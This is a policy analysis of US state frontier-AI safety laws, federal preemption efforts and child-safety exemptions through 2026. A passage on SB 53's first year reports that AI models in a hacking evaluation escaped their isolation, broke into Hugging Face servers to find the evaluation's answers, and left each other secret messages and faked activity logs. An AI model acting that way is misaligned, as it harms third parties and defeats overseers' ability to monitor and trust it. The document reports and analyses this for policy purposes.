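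| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Agency that receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
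| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* singles out the change from training costs to revenue. This change helps well-funded startups. A company that had spent $200 million training models but earned little would have had to follow the whole June version. Under the amended act, it only has to publish basic information about each model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report incidents.

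New York's law is still stronger in a few respects. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase that California's statute lacks. Large developers must also file an ownership statement and pay the new office's costs. That office can write regulations and consider requiring further reports, so New York could tighten some of its rules without new legislation.

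Both sponsors of the RAISE Act complained of pressure from the industry. Fox News reported that Assemblymember Alex Bores saw an effort to defeat him at the polls as partly a "message to the governor". Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote that New York could lead on AI safety or cave in to the technology companies behind the push for a federal ban on state AI laws. Gounardes had also sponsored the state's 2024 law on minors' social media feeds.

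### Both laws under the House ban

The House version of the moratorium would have made almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act unenforceable until July 2035. It covered any state law regulating AI models, and these two laws regulate nothing else. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* described it more narrowly, as a ban on enforcing laws that specifically target AI, but both laws fit that description too.

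The moratorium's exceptions, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) called narrow, would not have covered SB 53 or the RAISE Act. One exception protected provisions that carried criminal penalties, but both laws provide only for civil ones. Another protected laws meant to remove obstacles to AI, while these laws add obligations. The exception for generally applicable laws required a state to treat AI the same as other systems with comparable functions. The two laws could not meet that condition because they apply from a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and ordinary products are not trained.

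If the House ban had become law, California could have tried to save two parts of SB 53. The ban applied only to AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", so the state might have argued that it could still demand reports on models a company used internally and never sold. That argument would have been difficult because large developers have staff and data centers in several states. The whistleblower section had a better chance, since it governs how an employer treats its staff and an employee can sue under it without the state's involvement. California might therefore have been left with something close to the modest bill that SB 53 was on 1 July.

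The RAISE Act had no whistleblower section for New York to fall back on. The state could have kept the act and asked companies to comply voluntarily, but its attorney general could not have sued those that refused.

### Both laws under the Senate versions

The Senate's later drafts would have affected these laws only if California and New York took federal money. How hard it would have been to refuse that money changed during the last week of June.

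The 25 June text arguably put all BEAD funding at risk. In 2023 the Commerce Department had allocated about $1.86 billion of that funding to California and $665 million to New York. Neither state's governor had yet signed a frontier-safety law, and either would have been very unlikely to give up that much broadband money to sign one. On this broad reading, the funding condition would have worked almost as well as the House ban.

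The 27 June rewrite bound only states that took some of the new $500 million. If the Commerce Department had divided this money in the same proportions as the original program, California's share would have been about $22 million and New York's about $8 million. Both states could have afforded to decline, which would have left SB 53 and the RAISE Act fully enforceable while the moratorium was in force elsewhere.

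The Blackburn–Cruz compromise would have barred states from enforcing frontier-safety laws until July 2030, but only if they accepted the federal money.

Cantwell's warning that the Commerce Department might force states to join is the main reason to doubt that California and New York would have escaped the moratorium. Newsom signed SB 53 twenty-five days after the 4 September deadline for revised state broadband plans. If the department had withheld approval of California's plan until the state accepted the new money, Newsom would have been deciding on the bill with $1.86 billion in doubt. California would probably have sued, but Newsom would have had to decide long before a court ruled.

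Cruz had withdrawn the compromise, so the Senate struck the 27 June version on 1 July. Read literally, that version set a condition that California and New York could have escaped by forgoing about $30 million between them. The House ban did threaten the two states' laws, but popular accounts that the vote rescued them overstate the danger from the bill before the Senate.

### Why the child-safety exemption did not fit

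In a state that accepted the funding, the compromise would have treated frontier-safety laws worse than almost any other kind of AI law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, none of which were listed in the exemption. Neither act mentions children, and a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide would not count as a catastrophic risk under either one, because the harm would fall far short of 50 casualties in one incident.

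The closest match on the exemption's list is deceptive practices. Both acts forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a state could have argued that they were partly laws against deception. That argument might have saved this one prohibition, if a court had accepted that a rule binding only AI developers was generally applicable. States could also have used their ordinary consumer protection laws to sue a company that lied to customers about safety or broke a safety promise it had chosen to make. But those laws don't require a company to publish a safety framework or tell the state about an accident.

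Redrafting would not have solved the problem. A legislature can broaden a rule about suicide hotlines to cover services without AI, but it cannot do the same with a rule about the capabilities of AI models, because the models are the source of the risk.

California's SB 243 shows how much better a child-safety law would have fared. Newsom signed the bill, state senator Steve Padilla's measure on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025. It was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted that year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Companies that operate companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, including referring them to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user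 is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

The House ban would have blocked the state from enforcing SB 243 too. Under the compromise, California could have argued that the law was exempt because it concerned "child online safety". But SB 243 regulates only chatbots, so on the most natural reading it would have failed the condition about burdens on AI.

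SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue the company for at least $1,000 per violation. Since the pause would have bound only states, families could have argued that they could still sue under the law even while California could not enforce it. Private individuals could not have sued under the main provisions of the frontier-safety laws. SB 53 reserves its penalties for the attorney general, and the RAISE Act states that it creates no private right to sue.

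New York, like California, has both child safety laws and a law on frontier AI models. Its *General Business Law* now has one article on AI companions and another prohibiting unsafe companion features for minors. The RAISE Act is in the same body of law, just before the 2024 law on children's feeds.

### What the vote made possible

The timing suggests that the US Senate's vote removed an obstacle to both laws but did not cause either. California's Senate passed SB 53 six days after the US House approved a ban that would have blocked much of the state's AI legislation. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act two weeks later, while the US Senate was working on its own version of the ban. Lawmakers in both states voted before they knew whether their bills could be enforced.

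Wiener's decision to expand SB 53 on 9 July is the closest thing to evidence that the vote influenced state legislation. A legislator would be more willing to spend effort on a large bill once it was clear that Congress would not block it. But Newsom's expert group had published its final report in June, and Wiener attributed the new provisions to its recommendations. The report would have given him a reason to expand the bill in July whatever the Senate did.

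On 12 May, the day after the House committee released its text, Gounardes and Bores (2025), who wrote the RAISE Act, warned of a ten-year "regulatory vacuum" in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* and offered their bill as an example of what states could do instead. They said the ban would prevent states from enacting safeguards. The text barred only enforcement, but few legislators would fight the industry over a law that could not be enforced until 2035.

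Wiener objected on broader grounds. In a February 2026 speech in Washington, he called the Republican approach to preemption "ham handed" and argued that states should be free to act on technology when Congress does not, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026).

Gounardes and Bores did not mention children in their May statement. By 8 December, when Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws, they had put children first. *Trump's Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) accused technology companies of ignoring "the risks to our kids, our safety, and our future", and then defended the RAISE Act, which does nothing specifically for children. Gounardes and Bores had apparently learned that child safety was the most effective argument against preemption.

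The vote's importance also depends on how much these laws change what companies do. Bores told Utah Public Radio (2025) that the RAISE Act was largely based on commitments the companies had already made, and was meant to stop them from backsliding. SB 53's findings also state that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. If the moratorium had blocked both laws, most of these frameworks would still have existed, but companies could have weakened or dropped them without legal consequences. This was a realistic concern, since KQED reported in 2026 that the Future of Life Institute had found many frontier developers quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

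### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Some developers prepared documents specifically for it, including Anthropic, which published a compliance framework in December 2025. But in August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblower complaints from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general will begin publishing anonymized totals in January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether companies have reported any incidents.

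Outside groups can check what companies publish. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its Astra models. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so. If that is correct, the company may have violated both the duty to follow its own framework and the duty to summarize its assessments at release. The alleged omission matters because, by OpenAI's own account, Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, as Fortune (2026) had reported a few weeks earlier.

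The incident provisions had their first major test in July. During an evaluation of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models found a flaw in the system that isolated them from the internet, escaped, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the evaluation's answers. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions over about four days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 AI agents took part, and that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

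At the hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident clearly did not apply. Two require a death or bodily injury, one from tampering with a model's weights and the other from loss of control. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

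It is less clear whether the remaining kind of incident applies. It covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Faking activity logs looks like such deception. The act exempts evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and nothing suggests it meant to elicit log tampering. The state could reasonably have concluded that the incident did not add enough catastrophic risk to qualify. Still, the question was less clear-cut than the official's answer suggested. The Assembly's background paper left this kind of incident out of its summary of the law.

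*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the episode as evidence that the country needs better requirements for sharing information. Hugging Face had itself detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. OpenAI then let outside researchers investigate, on the condition that they not examine how well the company had responded.

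The RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident within 72 hours. Its definition of a safety incident included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That version would have been in force by late March 2026 if Hochul had signed it unchanged. The amended act copies California's definition, so even after it takes effect in January 2027, an identical incident may not have to be reported in either state.

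Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, began investigating the hack but does not appear to have sought a penalty from any company under SB 53 so far. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

In late August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed the year before (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By mid-September, Newsom had signed several new bills on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

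The state has also yet to settle many details of the original act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, identifies open questions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The study regards the law as a critical first step because it produces evidence that later laws can use. It also concludes that California needs to prepare for AI that automates AI research and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to its main definitions by 1 January 2027.

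### Frontier-safety laws in other states

Illinois became the third state with a frontier-safety law in 2026. Its legislature borrowed from California and New York but also required an independent auditor to check whether each developer is following its own safety policies, which neither state's original law did. This addresses the question that Bauer-Kahan could not answer about California. The sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, was unmoved by the president's threats against state AI laws, telling the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent" (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

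By October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) was treating the three laws as a common model built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, although another scholar at the institute had defended the moratorium a year earlier. In early September, legislators from the three states, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech of Illinois, jointly called on AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

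Laws on chatbots and children have spread more widely than frontier-safety laws. The Associated Press found in June 2026 that a growing number of Republican-led and Democratic-led states were restricting how chatbots interact with people, especially children. Only three states, all with Democratic governors, have frontier-safety laws, though the Illinois bill passed its legislature almost unanimously, with Republican votes.

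## November 2025 to March 2026: federal proposals that exempt child-safety laws

Supporters of preemption tried again within five months of the 99–1 vote. In November 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add a limit on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill. Because Congress passes an NDAA every year, members often attach measures that might not pass alone.

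### The defense bill and a second letter from attorneys general

On 25 November, 36 attorneys general from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories asked congressional leaders to reject any such limit, according to a release from the National Association of Attorneys General. The attorneys general of New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah, two Republicans and two Democrats, led the effort. Forty had signed in May, including the Republican attorneys general of Arkansas and Virginia, whose states were missing in November.

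The attorneys general gave children more attention than in May, naming them, along with seniors, as especially vulnerable to AI and citing recent incidents of "inappropriate or harmful interactions with users". But children were still one example among several. The release lists six kinds of state law that a ban would threaten, including laws on explicit deepfakes, deceptive practices, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls. None of the six is only for minors or deals with catastrophic risk.

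The attempt failed. In early December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that the defense bill was not the right place for the measure and that Republicans would look for another. Passage would have been harder than in July because the NDAA is not a reconciliation bill, so supporters would have needed at least seven votes from the Senate's Democratic caucus even if every Republican had agreed. The letter showed that many Republican state officials did not agree, but it arrived only about a week before Scalise spoke, and there is no sign that it changed the outcome.

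### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December with Cruz, Lutnick and Sacks beside him in the Oval Office. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot override a state law by itself. State AI laws therefore stayed enforceable unless a court or Congress intervened, as the law firm ZwillGen pointed out in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025).

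The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), repeats Cruz's argument that fifty sets of rules burden companies, especially startups. It adds that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and cites Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and, until Congress passes one, directs agencies to act against the most "onerous" state laws.

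| What the order requires | Deadline | Exempts child-safety laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days | No |
| Commerce Department list of onerous state AI laws | 90 days | No |
| Commerce Department notice denying some BEAD money to states on the list | 90 days | No |
| Review of whether other federal grants can carry similar conditions | None | No |
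| Federal Trade Commission statement on state laws that alter truthful AI outputs | 90 days | No |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | No |
| Recommendation to Congress for a preemptive law | None | Yes |

Under the order, the task force can argue in court that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The Institute for Law & AI reads the last ground as permission for the department to use any legal theory it can find. The department may need other theories because the first two grounds are weak. Few federal AI regulations exist for a state law to conflict with, and in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms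 affected were in other states.

The order revived the threat to states' broadband funding that the Senate had removed in July. States had budgeted roughly $21 billion of the $42.45 billion BEAD program for building networks, according to S&P Global, which left about half. The order told the Commerce Department to deny this remaining "non-deployment" money to states with onerous AI laws, as far as federal law allowed. A state that lost money this way could argue that the department had no power to impose a condition that Congress had considered and dropped.

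For other grants, the order directed agencies to consider requiring states not to pass conflicting AI laws. A state that already had such a law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. The 29 June compromise had included a similar condition, but only for states' shares of $500 million in new broadband money.

Two of the order's provisions could easily apply to frontier-safety laws, although the order does not name those laws. Commerce's list had to include any law that might force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are obvious candidates because they mostly require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws, and this standard could have displaced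 the same requirements. However, it is doubtful that the commission has authority over AI models, since Congress created it to regulate communications.

### Where the child-safety exemption applies

The order's introduction says that a national framework should ensure "that children are protected", but the exemption appears only in section 8, on legislation. That section directed two White House advisers to recommend a law to Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. They could not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, data centers and other AI infrastructure, or a state government's own use of AI. They could also exempt further topics.

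The exemption therefore limits only what the White House may ask Congress to do, not what the task force, the Commerce Department or the agencies that award grants may do. ZwillGen's summary, that the order carved child safety out of "federal preemption efforts", is broader than the text. So is the administration's statement, reported by the Associated Press, that it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. The administration may have meant this, but a state could not have held it to the promise in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

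The words "otherwise lawful" narrow the exemption further. Technology companies usually challenge child-safety laws on free-speech grounds, and if the administration believes that a law violates the First Amendment, it can recommend preempting that law without contradicting the order.

Within its limits, the exemption was better drafted than the one Cruz offered Blackburn in June. Section 8 protects "State AI laws relating to" child safety, regardless of whether they are generally applicable or how much they burden AI. California's SB 243 easily qualifies, although it probably would not have qualified under the June exemption.

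The order exempts child-safety laws, which answers one part of Blackburn's objection, but it does less for musicians. It says that a national framework should respect copyrights, but its list of exemptions leaves out laws on a person's voice and likeness, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

The exemption for child-safety laws did not satisfy some parents' advocates. In *Trump’s AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States*, the advocacy group PACT called the order an insult to parents and complained that AI would go almost wholly unregulated. Exempting state child-safety laws addresses that complaint only in states that pass them.

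### What the task force has done

The attorney general set up the task force on 9 January 2026, within the deadline. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a one-page memo, names the attorney general or a designee as chair and the associate attorney general as vice chair. The other members come from the department's leadership offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. The memo repeats the order's grounds for challenging state laws and makes no exception for laws about children.

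The other agencies were slower. On 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that three steps due on 11 March were overdue, including Commerce's list and the Federal Trade Commission's guidance. The delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission, whose deadline depended on when the list was published. In June, the Associated Press reported that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, and that the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state.

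The Justice Department has since taken part in two lawsuits against state AI laws, both brought by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 24 April it moved to join the company's case against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law the order had named. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but allowed deliberate discrimination to promote diversity.

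It is unclear whether this was the task force's work. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the department's announcement did not mention the task force. The department did not immediately answer when a reporter asked, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Associated Press wrote in June that the White House had given no indication of going to court over a state's AI law. That overlooks the Colorado case, unless the AP meant only suits the government files itself. Colorado soon repealed the law, but a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled it out in July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

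The second case concerned child safety much more directly. Minnesota had banned AI "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs. The law, HF 1606, applies to anyone who controls a website, app or program that lets users do this, whether or not they knew, and carries penalties of up to $500,000. Legislators passed it 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The state defended the law by pointing to the "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material that such software produces.

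The Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party, on 18 August. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that the department took no position on whether the judge should suspend the law. The department said it shared Minnesota's goal but the state had gone further than federal law, which requires a company to act knowingly and, for adults, covers only images made without consent. It noted that Minnesota's definition could cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned that excessive state rules could harm the economy and national security, and quoted Trump's complaint about "50 discordant" standards.

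Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward signed the filing. The January memo makes the associate attorney general the task force's vice chair, and Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the filing invoked the December order. The filing is the kind of work Trump created the task force to do, whether or not the task force formally handled the case.

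Minnesota's law protects adults as well as children. The state's motion to dismiss drew on the record of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 (less than 1%) were of children. Because that share was so small and the department's points about consent concern only adults, the department could reasonably say that it was not attacking protections for children. But suspending the law would have removed the protections for both groups. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that the judge refused on 4 September to suspend it.

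The department does not appear to have acted against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law by December 2026. Its argument against Colorado would not work against a law on safety frameworks, which does not treat people differently by race or sex. A claim that the state was compelling speech would have a better chance. In both of its cases, though, the department supported a company that had already sued, and no AI company appears to have brought a comparable suit against a frontier-safety law. OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53.

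In November 2026 the Justice Department announced another AI task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI. In *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, Dille (2026) reported that the task force would also be the department's main link to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force.

### Blackburn's draft

Blackburn had said in June 2025 that Congress should pass its own protections before it blocked state laws. On 18 March 2026, while running for governor of Tennessee, she published a 291-page discussion draft that would do both at once. Its full title, which includes the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry", forms the acronym TRUMP AMERICA AI. In her announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she praised Trump for seeking federal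 standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty". Mike Davis had used the phrase "AI amnesty" to oppose the compromise, and *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from her Senate office, quotes his endorsement of the draft.

Senator Blackburn's draft contains most of what she had said was missing. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, it includes KOSA's duty of care for platforms that minors use and rules to protect children from chatbots. It would also give AI developers a duty of care toward all users and end Section 230's liability shield for websites. The federal government, state attorneys general and private individuals could sue the developer of a defective AI system. Parents like Megan Garcia would then have a federal product liability claim and depend less on how each state's courts treat software.

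The draft is also stricter about frontier models in one important respect than California's SB 53, which never makes a company wait for the government before a release. It would create a Department of Energy program to evaluate advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control or use as weapons by adversaries. Developers would have to take part and supply information on request, and could not release a system until they had complied. The summary does not say that a model has to pass the evaluation, so a developer that cooperated fully might still be able to release a dangerous one.

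It is less clear which state laws would survive. The summary states only that the act would not preempt any "generally applicable law that may address artificial intelligence". The June 2025 compromise had a similar exemption, but with a condition about undue or disproportionate burdens. States would keep their laws on negligence and deceptive practices. The exemption would not protect a law written only for AI if another part of the act preempted it.

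An earlier version of Blackburn's bill would have overridden some state AI laws. She had published an outline by 19 December 2025, and the National Law Review found that the bill would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and "largely" preempt those on digital replicas. The March summary does not repeat either point, but it contains nothing that would protect SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Under the earlier terms, California and New York would have lost their frontier-safety laws in exchange for federal evaluations. This was subject-matter preemption, which, unlike the 2025 moratorium, replaces state laws with a federal rule on the same topic.

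The provision on digital replicas is more surprising, because it could have displaced much of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Blackburn had broken with Cruz partly to protect. But her draft also contains the NO FAKES Act, which would create a similar federal right. She had never objected to replacing state law with federal law that provided the same protections.

### The White House framework

Two days after Blackburn's release, the White House published the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the recommendations that the executive order had called for. It contains more than two dozen proposals in seven sections, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). The framework is not binding and has no bill text, and Latham & Watkins called it a "wish list".

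The framework puts protecting children first. It asks Congress for privacy protections and age verification on AI services that children are likely to use, and for tools that let parents manage that use, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2025 moratorium had offered no federal protection. The White House had therefore moved from only exempting state child-safety laws to proposing some federal rules.

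The White House wanted these rules to be light. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) reports that the framework warns against vague standards, open-ended liability and fragmented state regulation. Blackburn's draft has at least two of these features. Its general duty to prevent foreseeable harm leaves the details to courts, and its private right to sue exposes developers to claims of unpredictable total cost. Blackburn and the White House both said they were carrying out Trump's call for a single national rulebook, but they disagreed on how much it should require of AI companies.

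The framework and Blackburn's proposal differed most on frontier models. Latham & Watkins notes that the framework recommends no new federal regulatory body, whereas Blackburn's proposal would let the Department of Energy delay a release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) refers to the government's ability to address national security concerns about AI. Those concerns could include some of the same dangers, but the reference is much less specific than a required evaluation.

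Crossan and colleagues describe the framework's preemption of state laws as "targeted". The order had barred any proposal in the framework to preempt lawful child-safety laws, but it had no exemption for frontier-safety laws. The Associated Press summarized the proposal as preempting state AI laws that did not fit the administration's view of regulation. It would have exposed SB 53 and the RAISE Act to preemption and given Congress no reason to replace them with a federal evaluation. Someone concerned about catastrophic risk could have considered Blackburn's draft as a trade but would mostly have lost under the framework.

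Neither proposal had much immediate effect. The law firm Manatt wrote in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* that Blackburn had not formally introduced her draft and that it was unlikely to advance as written.

### Utah's HB 286

While the White House was preparing its framework, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and former Google executive, was trying to pass a bill that combined the two subjects, HB 286, which he had introduced for the 2026 session. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* says he drafted it with advice from AI experts and child-safety groups. The announcement also claims that 90 percent of Utah voters supported the bill, although almost any measure described as protecting children polls well.

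The bill treats catastrophic risk and child safety in parallel. The 28 January version of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. Its thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk closely match those of SB 53. A large frontier developer would also have needed a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that was likely to attract minors and had at least a million monthly users.

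The child protection plan would have had to explain how the company assessed the danger that its chatbot would seriously harm a minor, what it did about that danger, and how it used outside evaluators. The bill covered chatbot behavior that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a minor's death, injury (including through self-harm) or severe emotional distress. Companies would also have had to publish summaries of their assessments before putting a new model into such a chatbot.

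Under both halves, a company had 15 days to report a critical safety incident or an incident involving a child, and the attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Requiring reports of child incidents filled a gap in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, under which harm to a single child is far too small to count as catastrophic. But the requirement for a child protection plan applied only to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. Character Technologies, which Garcia sued, was almost certainly too small to be covered.

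A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286. On 12 February the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr., a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda". The memo gave no legal reason and did not mention children. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) was the first to report the memo.

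Fiefia's supporters stressed the child-safety half of the bill, which the memo did not address. Americans for Responsible Innovation used the headline *White House pressures Utah to drop kids AI safety bill*, and the law firm Mintz (2026) contrasted the memo with the order's exemption for child-safety laws. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), published in the conservative Washington Examiner on 4 March, argued that the bill created no new agency and gave private lawyers no right to sue. The bill still failed, and PYMNTS wrote that the letter "had its intended effect". The sequence of events supports this, although legislatures also drop many bills that no president has opposed.

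The child protection plan therefore did not protect the rest of the bill from White House opposition. The order's exemption limits only what the White House recommends to Congress, so it did not apply to a memo sent to state legislators. The White House publicly opposed a Republican's bill on children's safety only two months after promising to leave such laws alone.

It is harder to tell which half the White House objected to. It more likely objected to the frontier-safety half, which closely followed laws in California and New York that the administration disliked. But if that was the only problem, the White House could have asked Fiefia to remove it. The two plans were in separate sections, and the bill already allowed one part to stand if a court struck down another. Calling the bill "unfixable" suggests either that the administration disliked both plans or that it did not want to negotiate.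 Axios described the memo as a sign that the administration was starting to intervene in state legislatures.

Bills that dealt only with chatbots did better that year. By June, Republican-led Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had passed restrictions on how chatbots interact with people, as had Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon. Connecticut's law bars companion chatbots from interacting with minors unless their makers have programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behavior and given parents tools to manage their use. Unlike Fiefia's plan, such a law can apply to a small company that has never trained a frontier model.

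## April to December 2026: preemption offered in exchange for child-safety law

The March 2026 proposals made no progress, but in April the administration's attitude to AI risk began to change. That month Anthropic announced Mythos, a model far better at hacking than earlier systems. Until then, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the White House had addressed AI's national security risks mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. In early June, Trump ordered a voluntary program to test frontier models before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone.

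In the same weeks, a bipartisan group of House members proposed federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year limit on state laws about AI development. Blackburn was negotiating a different deal with the White House, in which Congress would preempt some state AI laws and pass the child-safety and deepfake bills she had promoted for years.

### Blackburn's package

Axios revealed the talks in the second week of June. Blackburn's spokesperson confirmed that the senator was leading them and named three parts of the package: the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements. The spokesperson said the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". Axios noted that the White House had lacked Blackburn's support in its previous attempt, and that it would be key to passing anything.

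The offer was close to what she had asked for when she abandoned the 2025 compromise. Cruz's moratorium would have taken effect at once, with no guarantee that KOSA would follow. In the new package, Congress would pass both together.

Loesel's *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (2026), a critique from a free-market think tank, describes the main bills. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal property right in each person's voice and likeness and require platforms to take down unauthorized copies when notified. The age checks would probably come from the App Store Accountability Act, which would require app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor could download an app or install a major update.

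That week, staff from several White House offices, including people connected to the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and to Melania Trump, met child-safety groups to discuss KOSA and the app store bill. The staff reportedly expressed support, although an official said the administration had no formal position. The groups also wanted Hawley's GUARD Act, which would require companion chatbots to verify their users' ages. KOSA was written for social media, so the package had a gap on chatbots.

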